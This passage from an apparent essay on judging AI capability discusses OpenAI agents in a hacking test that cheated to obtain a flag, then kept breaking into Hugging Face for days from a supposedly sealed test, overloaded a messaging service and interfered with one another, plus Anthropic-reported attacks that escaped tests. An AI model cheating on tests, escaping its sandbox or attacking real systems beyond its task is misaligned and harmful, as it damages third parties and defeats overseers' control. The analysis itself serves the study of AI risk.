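The attack was also partly a mistake. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had got by cheating. They had read that the test also checked whether a model had found the flag in the intended way, so they continued attacking Hugging Face, in some cases for days. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the extra work added nothing to their scores. The agents were highly competent at breaking in but wrong about whether they needed to, so classifying the harm as either competent or incompetent would leave out part of the explanation.

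Some of the damage did not help the agents at all. By July 4, they had sent so much traffic to the messaging service they used that it stopped working, and their messages were lost when OpenAI rebuilt the service. Agents also interfered with one another. A few refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards. It later measured how often a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also found that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The agents had the skill in any case, but the damage depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the test.

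### Grave damage without superintelligence

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the experimenters. He thinks OpenAI took a common kind of software, added dangerous features and removed restrictions because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

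The comparison fairly describes OpenAI's precautions but not its agents' abilities. A car that crashes is bad at driving, but the agents showed skill by getting into places that engineers had tried to keep them out of. Newer models have since broken into the UK institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Newport is right, though, that a disaster can be evidence of both a machine's skill and its makers' negligence, and that competent software doesn't excuse the people who release it.

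Newport also denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build a superintelligence, and says that many key technical innovations would have to come first. That is harder to believe after a year in which AI has proved famous conjectures and begun writing much of its own code. He expects more "cyber mayhem" from these companies if they continue as they are, even if they never build a superintelligence.

Müller and Cannon end their paper by suggesting that highly capable instrumental AI may pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large and lasting damage that might fall short of human extinction. They add that the problem of controlling AI would then take "a very different shape". The people in charge would have less reason to worry about a system with exceptional general intelligence and more reason to check what each system has access to. Knight's program, for example, couldn't have held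 a conversation or won a game of chess, but it had access to the firm's money and could spend it faster than anyone could stop it.

### When nothing goes wrong

A machine that has never hurt anyone may still be very capable. It might have no harmful goal or no means of doing harm, or safeguards might be stopping it. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured gives some idea of how misleading a clean record can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks into other systems in 20% of its runs under test conditions and in 0.2% with ordinary safeguards. Someone who watched 50 runs with those safeguards would have about a 90% chance of seeing no break-ins, even though the model's skills were the same in both conditions.

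People can also overlook harm. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed the attack. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January, which it found in August. It then used software to scan about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

A year without harm is only slightly more probable if a machine is incompetent than if it is competent and has no reason to do harm. Such a year would be stronger evidence of incompetence if the machine had a harmful goal, the means to pursue it and nobody in its way, because a competent machine would then probably succeed. Few people would want to arrange that in the real world. They could give a copy of the machine such a goal in a sealed simulation, but they would have to be sure it was sealed. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the organizations in Anthropic's report all began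 in tests that were supposed to be sealed.
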